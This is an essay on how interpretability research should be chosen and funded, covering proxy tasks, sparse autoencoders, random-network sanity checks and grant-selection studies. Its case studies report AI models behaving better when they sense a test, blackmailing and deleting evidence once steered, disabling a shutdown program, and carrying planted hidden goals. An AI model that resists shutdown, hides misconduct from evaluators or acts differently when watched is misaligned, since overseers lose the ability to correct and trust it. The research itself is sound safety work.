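The team found useful things, but its understanding of the models was very incomplete each time. It suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb. If this is right, work that needs only the main factors can be useful now, but understanding a whole network also requires understanding the rules of thumb, which nobody knows how to approach.

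Models had also become more interesting to study. Newer ones recognise when they are being tested, exploit flaws in their training rewards and show hints of scheming, so researchers can now observe problems that used to be hypothetical. Wiblin summarises the change in Nanda's view of interpretability as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

The team calls ambitious work one bet among several. It doesn't want this work to stop, but it would like the next researcher who joins the field to choose something else. It differs most from Gao on how to judge ambitious work. Gao measures how completely and simply an explanation accounts for a model, while the team wants to know what people can do with the explanation.

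### Focused projects

For a project that starts with a problem, the team recommends these steps:

1. Write down a theory of change for helping advanced AI go well.
2. Choose a problem on that path as the North Star, an intermediate goal that would help if reached.
3. Turn the North Star into a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models. A good one has to be convincing: if the researchers succeeded at it, they would believe they had made progress towards the North Star.
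4. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering vectors. Develop a new method only if these fail.

The theory of change usually stays the same throughout, but researchers can adjust the North Star and the proxy task as they learn more.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this pattern in a project that the team supervised at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a simplified history of the project. They wanted to improve fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Fine-tuning can go wrong when every example contains a misleading cue. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Their North Star was to control what a model learns when nobody can remove such a cue from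 the data. Their proxy task was to fine-tune a model on data in which every example had a cue, and stop it from learning the cue without changing the data.

Several of their ideas failed. One was to remove unwanted concepts from the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight. They also went through several datasets. The method that worked, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes the unwanted concepts from the model's activations while it trains. For a single concept, the calculation is

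**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**

where **a** is the list of activations, **v** is a direction of length one that represents the concept, and **a** · **v** measures how far the activations point that way. Training can't reward the model for using a concept that is missing, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way. The method can help prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

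Casademunt and Juang knew their goal from the start, but not how to reach it. If a funder had also made them commit to a method, they might have chosen one of those that failed.

### Exploratory projects

When curiosity drives the work, the team lets researchers choose the proxy task later:

1. Start in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as a real case of deception by a deployed model, or the way a model reasons through a hard problem.
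2. Set a time box, a period of free exploration whose length is fixed in advance. The team aims for two weeks, and at least once every few days its researchers stop to ask what the big idea is.
3. When the time is up, look for a proxy task that would confirm the finding, ideally with help from someone outside the project.
4. If no task turns up, extend the exploration once, again for a fixed period, or drop it and try something else.

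Two weeks is a target, and the team accepts that slow or expensive experiments need longer. It is stricter about which models qualify. Toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave do not, because it is too easy to spend the time on quirks that won't carry over to advanced systems. The team holds projects on these models to a higher standard and wants a convincing North Star and proxy task.

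Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models hallucinate when they stumbled on components that seemed to be active for a name only if the model could recall facts about it, or only if it couldn't. To test whether these components affected the model's answers, they used them to steer the model. It then hallucinated answers where it would otherwise have responded "I don't know", or responded "I don't know" to simple questions.

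Only after the discovery did the team choose its proxy task, which was to find an intervention that changes whether a model answers or declines. The team could not have named a test at the start for something it did not know existed. Choosing the task late creates a risk, because many steering vectors would interfere with a model's ability to say "I don't know". The team considers this result more than a trick because the search that found the components made no reference to declining to answer.

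Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin also explored before testing a hypothesis, starting by comparing a model trained to reason with its base model. The two models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue quite well. They guessed that the base model could backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They tested this with a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

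For less experienced researchers, the team often recommends combining the two procedures. The researchers set a provisional proxy task, explore for a few days and then reconsider the task. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and found some awareness of being tested and a model writing that "my trust in reality is fading". The team reports that this work was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

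### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the proxy task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true and the North Star helps them judge whether it is useful. He thinks a test is necessary because researchers easily fool themselves, including his own team, which spent months improving SAEs on a measure that gave little evidence of their value.

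*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily this can happen. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

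Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by applying their methods to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Saliency maps, probes, SAEs and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of such networks. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The real model's later layers looked somewhat better, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the copies. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review.

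The comparison gives a probability that a random network would do as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If, say, 30 match it, the p-value is 31/101, or about 31 per cent, and the researcher has little evidence that training produced what she found.

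In another of the experiments, which is directly relevant to the Eiffel Tower project, researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's representations of their names. The probes explained about 45 per cent of the variation using the representations before the first layer, and about 38 per cent after those representations had passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, so the model had learned something more about location. But a researcher who compared her probe only with guessing might conclude that a layer had computed the Eiffel Tower's location when it had only preserved information already in its input.

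A practical task doesn't remove this danger. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that an empty explanation can also score well on a benchmark of usefulness if nobody compares it with an explanation of a random network or reports the uncertainty. Choosing the task after the discovery adds to the risk. If a researcher tries 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. She can guard against this by reporting the tests that failed and repeating the successful one on new data. She doesn't have to explore more cautiously, and the paper's proposed statistical framework isn't meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce ideas for testing.

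A real effect can fit more than one explanation. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a method from David Bau's group that edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But a model edited this way may also answer "Rome" if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. The edit seems to have added a new fact so strongly that it overrode the old one and some unrelated ones. Both explanations fit the directions to Rome, so a good proxy task needs to test a prediction on which they differ.

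### What quick tests might miss

Ngo and Bau fear that demands for usefulness turn people away from deep discoveries, and the team accepts that its time limits might prevent some breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but they expect the field to have too much of it anyway, because many researchers enjoy it most. They describe the two weeks as a check-in, after which a researcher with new ideas or signs of progress can carry on if she consciously decides to, and one whose approach has failed can try another on the same problem.

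The check helps only if good directions already look better than bad ones when it is made. Suppose one direction in 20 would lead to an important result after six months (all these figures are invented). A researcher who always finishes what she starts can expect 0.1 such results a year. If she checks after two weeks, and good directions pass 60 per cent of the time but bad ones only 10 per cent, she can expect about 0.31, because she spends far less time on bad ones. If good directions also pass only 10 per cent of the time, she can expect about 0.06. The team's advice is sound for research that shows promise early, but the team recommends a longer period for work such as developing new architectures, where results take longer. It would also relax its limits for researchers with unusually good judgement and access to new models, such as Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic.

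Researchers might also get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the North Star. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic liar. The team recommends continually looking for ways that progress on the task could fail to advance the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task when it stops being informative. This works only if researchers can imagine how a future model will differ. One reader pointed out that a current model may reveal a secret when a tester writes the opening words of its answer, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. He suggested training current models to know about the trick, to see which methods still work. The reply was that such models are good for testing one specific thing but poor for exploration, and that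 a real model is better if it shows the problem.

Some problems have no good proxy task yet. The team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in activations instead of words, but it doesn't know what those models will look like. It usually recommends waiting until better examples appear. Astra's design allows more computation between written words, which suggests that better examples could appear soon, and researchers who wait for them may have little time. Another reader proposed an exception for people who can explain both why a proxy task is hard to find and why the work is worthwhile without one. The response was that this standard seemed reasonable but would be hard to meet.

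The critic who calls pragmatic interpretability a trap points out that research on a model's internals takes extra effort, yet has to compete on the same tasks with methods that ignore them. The critic fears that eventually nobody will ask whether the surviving work taught them anything about the model. The critic's example is a technique that uses a language model to describe another model's activations. It can describe thoughts the activations don't contain, and people can't trace a description back to specific parts of the activations. It may therefore fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool. The critic wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a metric.

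The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In one of its examples, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. The team acknowledges that this example is flawed because the researchers had access to data containing a few obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could succeed with little more than a clever search. A simpler test of understanding is a prediction that could turn out wrong. Venhoff and Arcuschin didn't have to show that their way of comparing models was better than every other, because their contribution was an insight into reasoning.

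But the team also believes that most safety-relevant contributions are methods, since insights about today's models may not apply to later ones. It wants researchers to compare these methods with baselines, so the critic's worry is realistic for much of the work, though the result may not be bad. If a well-written prompt does a job as well as a steering vector, a developer should use the prompt. The researchers lose something only if they also discard what they learned from the steering vector.

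### Findings that change someone's decision

Orgad and colleagues instead ask for evidence that interpretability work is actionable. They call work actionable if its insights inform decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not have made otherwise. For example, a developer might change the training data, a doctor might overrule a diagnosis, or a regulator might check compliance.

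They rate work on two scales. Concreteness measures how precisely the researchers describe the action, from a remark that the finding "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation measures how well they have shown that the action helps. A detailed proposal for a new way to train models would score high on concreteness but low on validation if the researcher never tried it. The work by Schut and colleagues, who taught chess players concepts from AlphaZero, scores high on both.

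Under their checklist, researchers name a problem and an audience, propose an action, try it in a realistic setting where possible, and compare it with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. The comparison matters because interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged the work as not actionable enough.

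Orgad and colleagues ask for more than Google DeepMind's procedure does in some ways and less in others. Obeso and Ferrando confirmed their finding by changing a model's answers, but Orgad and colleagues would also want to know who could use it and whether it reduced invented facts better than a prompt. However, they set no deadline, and they accept that some exploratory work recommends no action and only gives later researchers something to build on. They also count better performance as a benefit, so a finding that helps someone design a more capable model can qualify. A funder who wants to reduce risk would also need to ask whether the action makes AI safer.

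| | Focused project | Exploratory project | Actionable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Theory of change, North Star and proxy task | A useful setting | A problem the work might eventually help solve |
| Evidence of success | Progress on the proxy task | A proxy task chosen after exploring | A better decision outside interpretability |
| Deadline | None specified | About two weeks, with one extension | None |

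### Whether the requirement is weaker or only later

For focused projects, the team still requires a theory of impact in advance. Exploratory projects face a different test, which comes later. In the project on reasoning, the North Star was simply to understand what a model learns when it is trained to reason. The team says that because this setting was already important, the proxy task only had to test the insight and needed no further connection to safety.

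The procedure therefore asks researchers to give only a loose reason to think that the setting matters before they start. Afterwards, they face a much stricter test of whether they have found something true. They don't have to explain at either stage how the finding would make the world safer, so the requirement is weaker than a full theory of impact, even though the deadline is demanding. Much of the requirement depends on the choice of setting, which the team admits is fuzzy and subjective.

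The Eiffel Tower researcher could begin without writing down her six steps, as long as she studied a current model in a setting that matters, such as one where it invents facts. After two weeks, she might predict that weakening the components she had found would make the model admit it didn't know where the tower is. If the prediction was correct, she could continue. Nobody would have asked whether auditors would use her tool or whether it would work on later models. A colleague who doubted her fourth step could no longer stop the project before it began. The researcher could therefore still work for months on a true finding that fails at that step.

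## Whether useful interpretability results were foreseen

Stopping a project over a weak fourth step makes sense only if people can tell beforehand which findings will be useful, and Ngo thinks they rarely can. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, discusses five recent pieces of work that offer a small test of Ngo's claim. They differ in how much the researchers knew at the start about what they were looking for, and in whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

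### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable version of any activation, which would make many other kinds of interpretability work easier. But the team had no direct way to measure progress towards this. It spent the first half of 2024 improving two metrics, how closely an SAE approximates the activations and how few features it uses to do so. The team found better designs, and nothing broke when it applied SAEs to very large models, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much in those months. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

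Good scores on these measures can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This could happen if, for instance, two features often appear together and the SAE reproduces their sum with a single direction instead of separating them.

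In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including requests hidden in a kind of jailbreak the detector had never seen. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, which can use every activation. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful SAE features to do better on new jailbreaks because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

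They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 to check the detectors on similar material. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, so a detector couldn't succeed by flagging alarming words alone. The score was the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

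The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar material and about 0.999 on the new datasets. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new datasets. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

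The trouble arose partly because an SAE's approximation leaves out information. When the team trained a linear probe on the approximation instead of the real activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on similar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. Testing only on similar prompts would have missed almost all of the loss.

SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the examples and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this difference and others like it. This probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

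But simpler methods can find such faults as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that they only occasionally beat the alternatives. The researchers could also spot misleading clues in a dataset by looking at the texts an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. There are a few exceptions, such as a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse when the data was only in English.

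Smith and colleagues did not consider their result decisive, because the task may have been a poor test of SAEs. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not do best at the task. But other groups had found similarly weak results when using SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them, and the team decided to make SAE research a lower priority. It still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as the features for known and unknown names.

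The experiment also had a useful result that the team had not been looking for. The team had included the linear probe only for comparison, but it was so accurate and took so little compute that Smith and colleagues expected it to have many practical uses in monitoring advanced models for unsafe behaviour. They knew their tool well and had a clear purpose for it, but still wrongly predicted which method would achieve that purpose.

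### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives one of two accounts of how the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested began. According to this account, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When steered this way, the model blackmailed people more often in tests.

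Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's 2025 safety report, gives a more orderly account. Anthropic wanted to audit the model's internals before release, in case ordinary tests had missed subtle misbehaviour. Its researchers used an SAE to compare the finished model with an earlier version from its training. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. The model also said more often that it thought it was being tested. Because of these two findings, the audit focused mainly on test awareness.

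Both accounts could be true. The team had a general purpose, and Nanda's discussion group had given auditing one of its highest ratings in 2022. But neither account suggests that anyone expected this particular result.

Anthropic's main experiment used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students and could delete the evidence before an inspection without leaving a record. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, and in over 80 per cent of cases it said that it seemed to be in a test.

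The researchers then tried 14 steering vectors. Ten came from SAE features and four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other. All 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. With most of them, the model misbehaved in no scenarios or in 1 to 5 per cent. The usually quoted figure of roughly 8 per cent comes from the most effective vector. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of scenarios.

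The effect also depended on the test. In scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the new model's improvement.

Steering might have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Anthropic first tested whether any strong disturbance would have the same effect by steering with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features, and the model never misbehaved. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address Nanda's worry that a vector for test awareness might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.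 But a model could have learned to associate tests with good behaviour, and a vector might then contain both ideas even though the prompts mention only one.

The transcripts also leave some doubt. In the scenario about the confidential techniques, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually do discuss it. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. Researchers could learn more from models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. With such a model, researchers can check whether steering brings out the behaviour they trained or something else.

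A simpler approach would be to discard every answer in which the model says it is in a test. That would have left fewer than 20 of the 100 scenarios, and it fails if the model recognises a test without saying so. In the file-deletion example, the unsteered model never mentioned a test, but steering still changed what it did. Developers could also write more realistic tests, but models can recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most of the easy ways to do this. Google DeepMind's team can't think of a method it would expect to beat steering here. This case is therefore one of the stronger answers to Segerie's claim that other methods work better.

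The vectors were simple. Google DeepMind's team had expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as being tested, but it reports that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best. SAEs were more useful earlier in the audit, when they showed that the model's internal signs of test awareness had grown during training. People had warned for years that models might behave differently when tested, but they had not foreseen the best tool for the problem. Someone planning for it in 2024 might have spent the year improving SAEs.

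### Asking what the Assistant is

Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many tools on it until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

A project led by Christina Lu started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that developers train a language model to play. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually noticed that the characters a model can play seemed to differ mainly in how closely they resemble the Assistant. They settled on practical tasks, such as making a model harder to jailbreak, only after noticing this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that the project might have gone nowhere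 if they had tried to choose such tasks at the start.

In the finished work, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the average across characters from the model's activations when it behaved normally. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how much a model is behaving as the Assistant.

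Models moved away from the Assistant persona in some conversations even when nobody was trying to make them. Requests for help with code or editing kept them in that persona, while philosophical discussions about AI and conversations with emotionally vulnerable users led them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, a model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how far the activations must point towards the Assistant. If **v** is the direction and τ the minimum, the method replaces the activations **a** with

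**a**′ = **a** − min(**a** · **v** − τ, 0)**v**

When **a** · **v** is at least τ, the subtracted term is zero and the activations don't change. If it is 2 below τ, the formula adds 2**v**, which brings the activations up to the minimum. Lu and colleagues applied this to several layers at once. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

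Considerable risk remained. Without the method, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 per cent. Lu and colleagues also tried many settings and reported the results for the best one. Their main comparison was with the unaltered model, which doesn't show whether a better prompt or more training would have worked as well. They tested mid-sized models that were not trained to reason, and they say using the method in a real product remains an open challenge.

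No one could have described this use at the start, because it depends on a direction that the team had not yet found. But an earlier study that Lindsey co-wrote had shown that directions in a model's activations can control character traits such as flattery. That gave the team good reason to think they might find a similar direction for the Assistant.

### Hidden goals and shutdown resistance

The auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which researchers looked for a goal planted in a model, was meant from the beginning as practice for finding hidden goals in powerful AI systems. Such practice requires a model whose goal somebody already knows. SAEs turned out to be useful for finding the planted goal, which fits their record as a tool for discovery.

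Planning the game's purpose in advance did not guarantee a good test. Some of the researchers could win by searching the training documents, which an auditor of a real system might not have. Google DeepMind's team still thinks the game taught people a lot about identifying hidden goals. The game also let people compare methods, as planned.

The team's own study of shutdown resistance also began with a clear question about whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. The model could see the shutdown program and sometimes disabled it to finish the problems, in some cases even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

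Studying the internals of a model as large as Gemini would have been expensive, so the team first read its chain of thought. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

The simple method was enough in this case, but the explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team suspects that models built for coding may treat the shutdown program as a puzzle to solve, but the team can't check without access to the models' internals. Reading the chain of thought also works only while models write down the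 reasoning that matters, and OpenAI reports that this has become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra.

### How much the researchers knew in advance

| Case | Aim at the start | What came of it | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | An interpretable version of any activation | A tool for discovering unexpected things | Linear probes detected harmful requests better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An audit, and a "what happens if" question | Evidence that tests had understated misbehaviour | A vector from one pair of prompts did at least as well as SAEs; no obvious alternative to steering |
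| Assistant persona | To learn what the Assistant is | Fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks, in experiments | Main comparison was with the unaltered model |
| Hidden-goal game | To practise finding a planted goal | A way to compare auditing methods | Searching the data could reveal part of the answer |
| Shutdown resistance | To learn whether apparent misalignment was real | An innocent explanation for Gemini's behaviour | Reading the reasoning and changing the prompt were enough |

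Before they started, the researchers in four of the five cases could name a problem they hoped to help with. The fifth, the Assistant project, began with just a question. A funder who required researchers only to name a problem would therefore have turned away only that project.

A funder who asked for every step would have received some wrong predictions. Google DeepMind's team would have predicted that SAEs would produce more reliable detectors and better steering vectors, and been wrong about both. Lindsey's team could have written something like the fifth step in the Eiffel Tower example, where auditors catch a model misbehaving, but it would have had trouble writing the first because it hadn't yet seen the model's internal signs of test awareness grow.

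Researchers needed interpretability least in the cases where they best foresaw its use. In the shutdown study they didn't need the model's internals, and in the auditing game a text search might have found much of the answer. The reason may be that a clear question makes it easier to see that a simple method will answer it. But with only five cases, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

These results are useful incremental work, the kind whose benefits Shah thinks people can often foresee. Ngo's strongest claim is about the most important breakthroughs, those on the scale of Newton's mechanics. If researchers couldn't predict the details of incremental work, they would probably do worse with a breakthrough. But they did know roughly which problems mattered, and Ngo gives too little weight to that kind of foresight.

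### Missing failures and tidy histories

All five examples come from a team arguing for a particular way of working, and the team chose them partly because they illustrate its argument. The team says its real reasons come from many more projects. Someone arguing for ambitious interpretability or for pure curiosity would have picked other cases and might have found a different pattern.

Failures are also much harder to find than successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about whether SAEs help with practical tasks. The positive studies it discusses each looked at a single example, and some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did. Smith and colleagues released their negative results as informal notes because they didn't think the results suited a paper. Researchers who abandon an exploration after a month may not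 write anything about it.

The unreported failures matter most for Lindsey's approach. To take two invented rates, if one in two explorations like the Assistant project leads to a useful result, and each exploration takes a month or two, a useful result takes two to four months on average. If only one in ten does, it takes ten to twenty months. The published project looks the same in either case. Failed planned projects also go unreported, so the missing record doesn't automatically favour planned projects.

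Researchers also describe the origins of their work after they know how it ended. Google DeepMind's team calls several of its project histories "stylised". Anthropic's system card makes the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work sound like a planned audit, while the other account of it makes it sound like playing around. *The Assistant Axis* presents its work as a test of whether the Assistant corresponds to a direction or region in the activations, and leaves out the month or two without a clear goal. A team could avoid this by writing down what it expects before each project and keeping the notes even when the project fails.

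Finally, Lindsey's team had advantages that most researchers lack. Its five members were among the first people to look inside new Anthropic models, and they could use private data from training. They were likely to find something interesting wherever they started, because so much had never been examined. An outside researcher couldn't have audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release or compared it with an earlier version from its training. The Assistant project is better evidence for open-ended exploration, because Lu and colleagues used models that anyone can download.

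## Whether asking for expected impact selects better research

Researchers seldom publish their failures, so we can't tell from the known interpretability projects whether asking applicants for expected impact would help funders choose better research. A funder would need to know how many useless projects had predictions of impact as convincing as those of the useful ones. Other sciences have much longer records of which research proved useful, and a few studies have used these records to compare ways of selecting research.

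### Expected impact as a filter

In a made-up example, a funder receives 100 proposals and can pay for 20. Two would lead to breakthroughs and the other 98 are dead ends, but she can't tell which are which. If she picks 20 at random, she funds 0.4 breakthroughs on average.

She could instead ask every applicant for a theory of impact, reject the unconvincing ones and pick 20 at random from the rest. If b is the share of breakthroughs that get through and d is the share of dead ends that do, the average number of breakthroughs she funds is

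20 × 2b / (2b + 98d)

provided that at least 20 proposals get through. This is more than 0.4 only if b is greater than d.

| Dead ends that get through | Breakthroughs that get through | Breakthroughs funded on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.78 |

In the last row, the funder rejects more than half of the breakthroughs and still does as well as in the second row, because she is also stricter with the dead ends. So Richard Ngo has to show that the requirement stops people like Newton more often than it stops people whose curiosity leads nowhere. Showing that it would have stopped Newton isn't enough. But a funder with enough money for all 100 projects would get both breakthroughs without a filter, and adding one could only lose them.

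Charbel-Raphaël Segerie expects the question to expose dead ends, such as a project whose only purpose is to list every feature in a model. Ngo expects it to stop breakthroughs in particular, because their uses are the hardest to describe. A funder who thinks b is equally likely to be 80 or 10 per cent, and that d is 40 per cent, would expect to fund 0.44 breakthroughs if she asked the question. That is slightly more than she would expect from picking at random, so she should ask. If she thought the higher value of b was less than about 44 per cent likely, she would do better to pick at random.

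Even funders who never ask about impact consider whether the experiments make sense and whether the applicant has done good work before. Requiring a theory of impact has to improve on those judgements, which is harder than improving on random selection.

### Grants for people and grants for projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports selected scientists and gives them great freedom to experiment. It tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, mostly supports projects. Its grants have short review cycles and deliverables that scientists define in advance, and scientists whose projects fail may struggle to renew their grants.

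*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of HHMI investigators and NIH-funded scientists. HHMI chooses outstanding people, who might have done better anyway, so the study gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who resembled the HHMI investigators, and it compared how much each group's output changed instead of comparing only the totals. To use invented figures, if the HHMI group went from two high-impact articles each to five while the NIH group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two articles each.

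The HHMI investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest the programme led them to explore new questions.

This is good evidence that some combination of patience and freedom helps established scientists, and it fits Ngo's view better than Segerie's. But the two systems differ in several ways, and the gain might come entirely from the longer horizon. Promising a deliverable is also different from having a theory of impact. The researcher in the Eiffel Tower example could promise a map of the components that retrieve a fact without saying how it would make anyone safer. She could also explain how her work would improve safety without promising anything by a particular date.

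HHMI also applies a demanding filter, but to people instead of projects. A high-impact article is one that influences other scientists, whether or not it improves anyone's health. Bau might accept that measure, but a funder paying to reduce risk would need to know whether the research went on to reduce it.

### Patents from basic and applied research

Patents are one sign that somebody outside the laboratory found a use for research. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat linked patents to 365,380 NIH grants, almost all those awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, usually one held by a university or hospital, but 31 per cent produced research that companies and other private inventors cited in their patents.

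Most of the uses therefore came from people other than the grant holders. This makes it harder for an applicant to predict who will use her work, because she has to guess what strangers will want to build. Patents on approved drugs show the same pattern. Fewer than 1 per cent of grants led directly to such a patent, while 5 per cent produced an article cited in one.

Li and colleagues then asked whether applied research had led to more patents than basic research. They used software to match each grant's summary to a standard list of medical terms, and counted a grant as disease-oriented if at least one matched term was a disease. Private patents cited research from 35 per cent of the disease-oriented grants, which made up half of the total, and from 30 per cent of the others.

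A funder who had chosen only disease-oriented grants would have gained very little. Out of 20 such grants, seven would have produced research that a patent cited, compared with about 6.5 out of 20 grants picked at random from the whole set.

Other ways of separating basic from applied work made even less difference. Grants for research on people and grants for other research led to patents at almost identical rates. Even research on simple organisms with no stated link to a disease did nearly as well as research on more complex ones. Grants that answered an NIH request for proposals on a particular problem had a similar record to grants for scientists' own ideas, with slightly more links to approved drugs. Li and colleagues also found little evidence that basic research is much more productive than applied research, either.

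All of these grants had passed NIH's review, so the study can't show what would have happened to rejected proposals. Reviewers may have accepted basic research only when it was unusually promising. An applicant can also have a clear theory of impact without mentioning a disease, for example if she studies how cells copy their DNA because copying errors can cause cancer. The study therefore shows that a grant's subject is a poor guide to its usefulness, but it shows much less about the quality of the applicant's reasoning.

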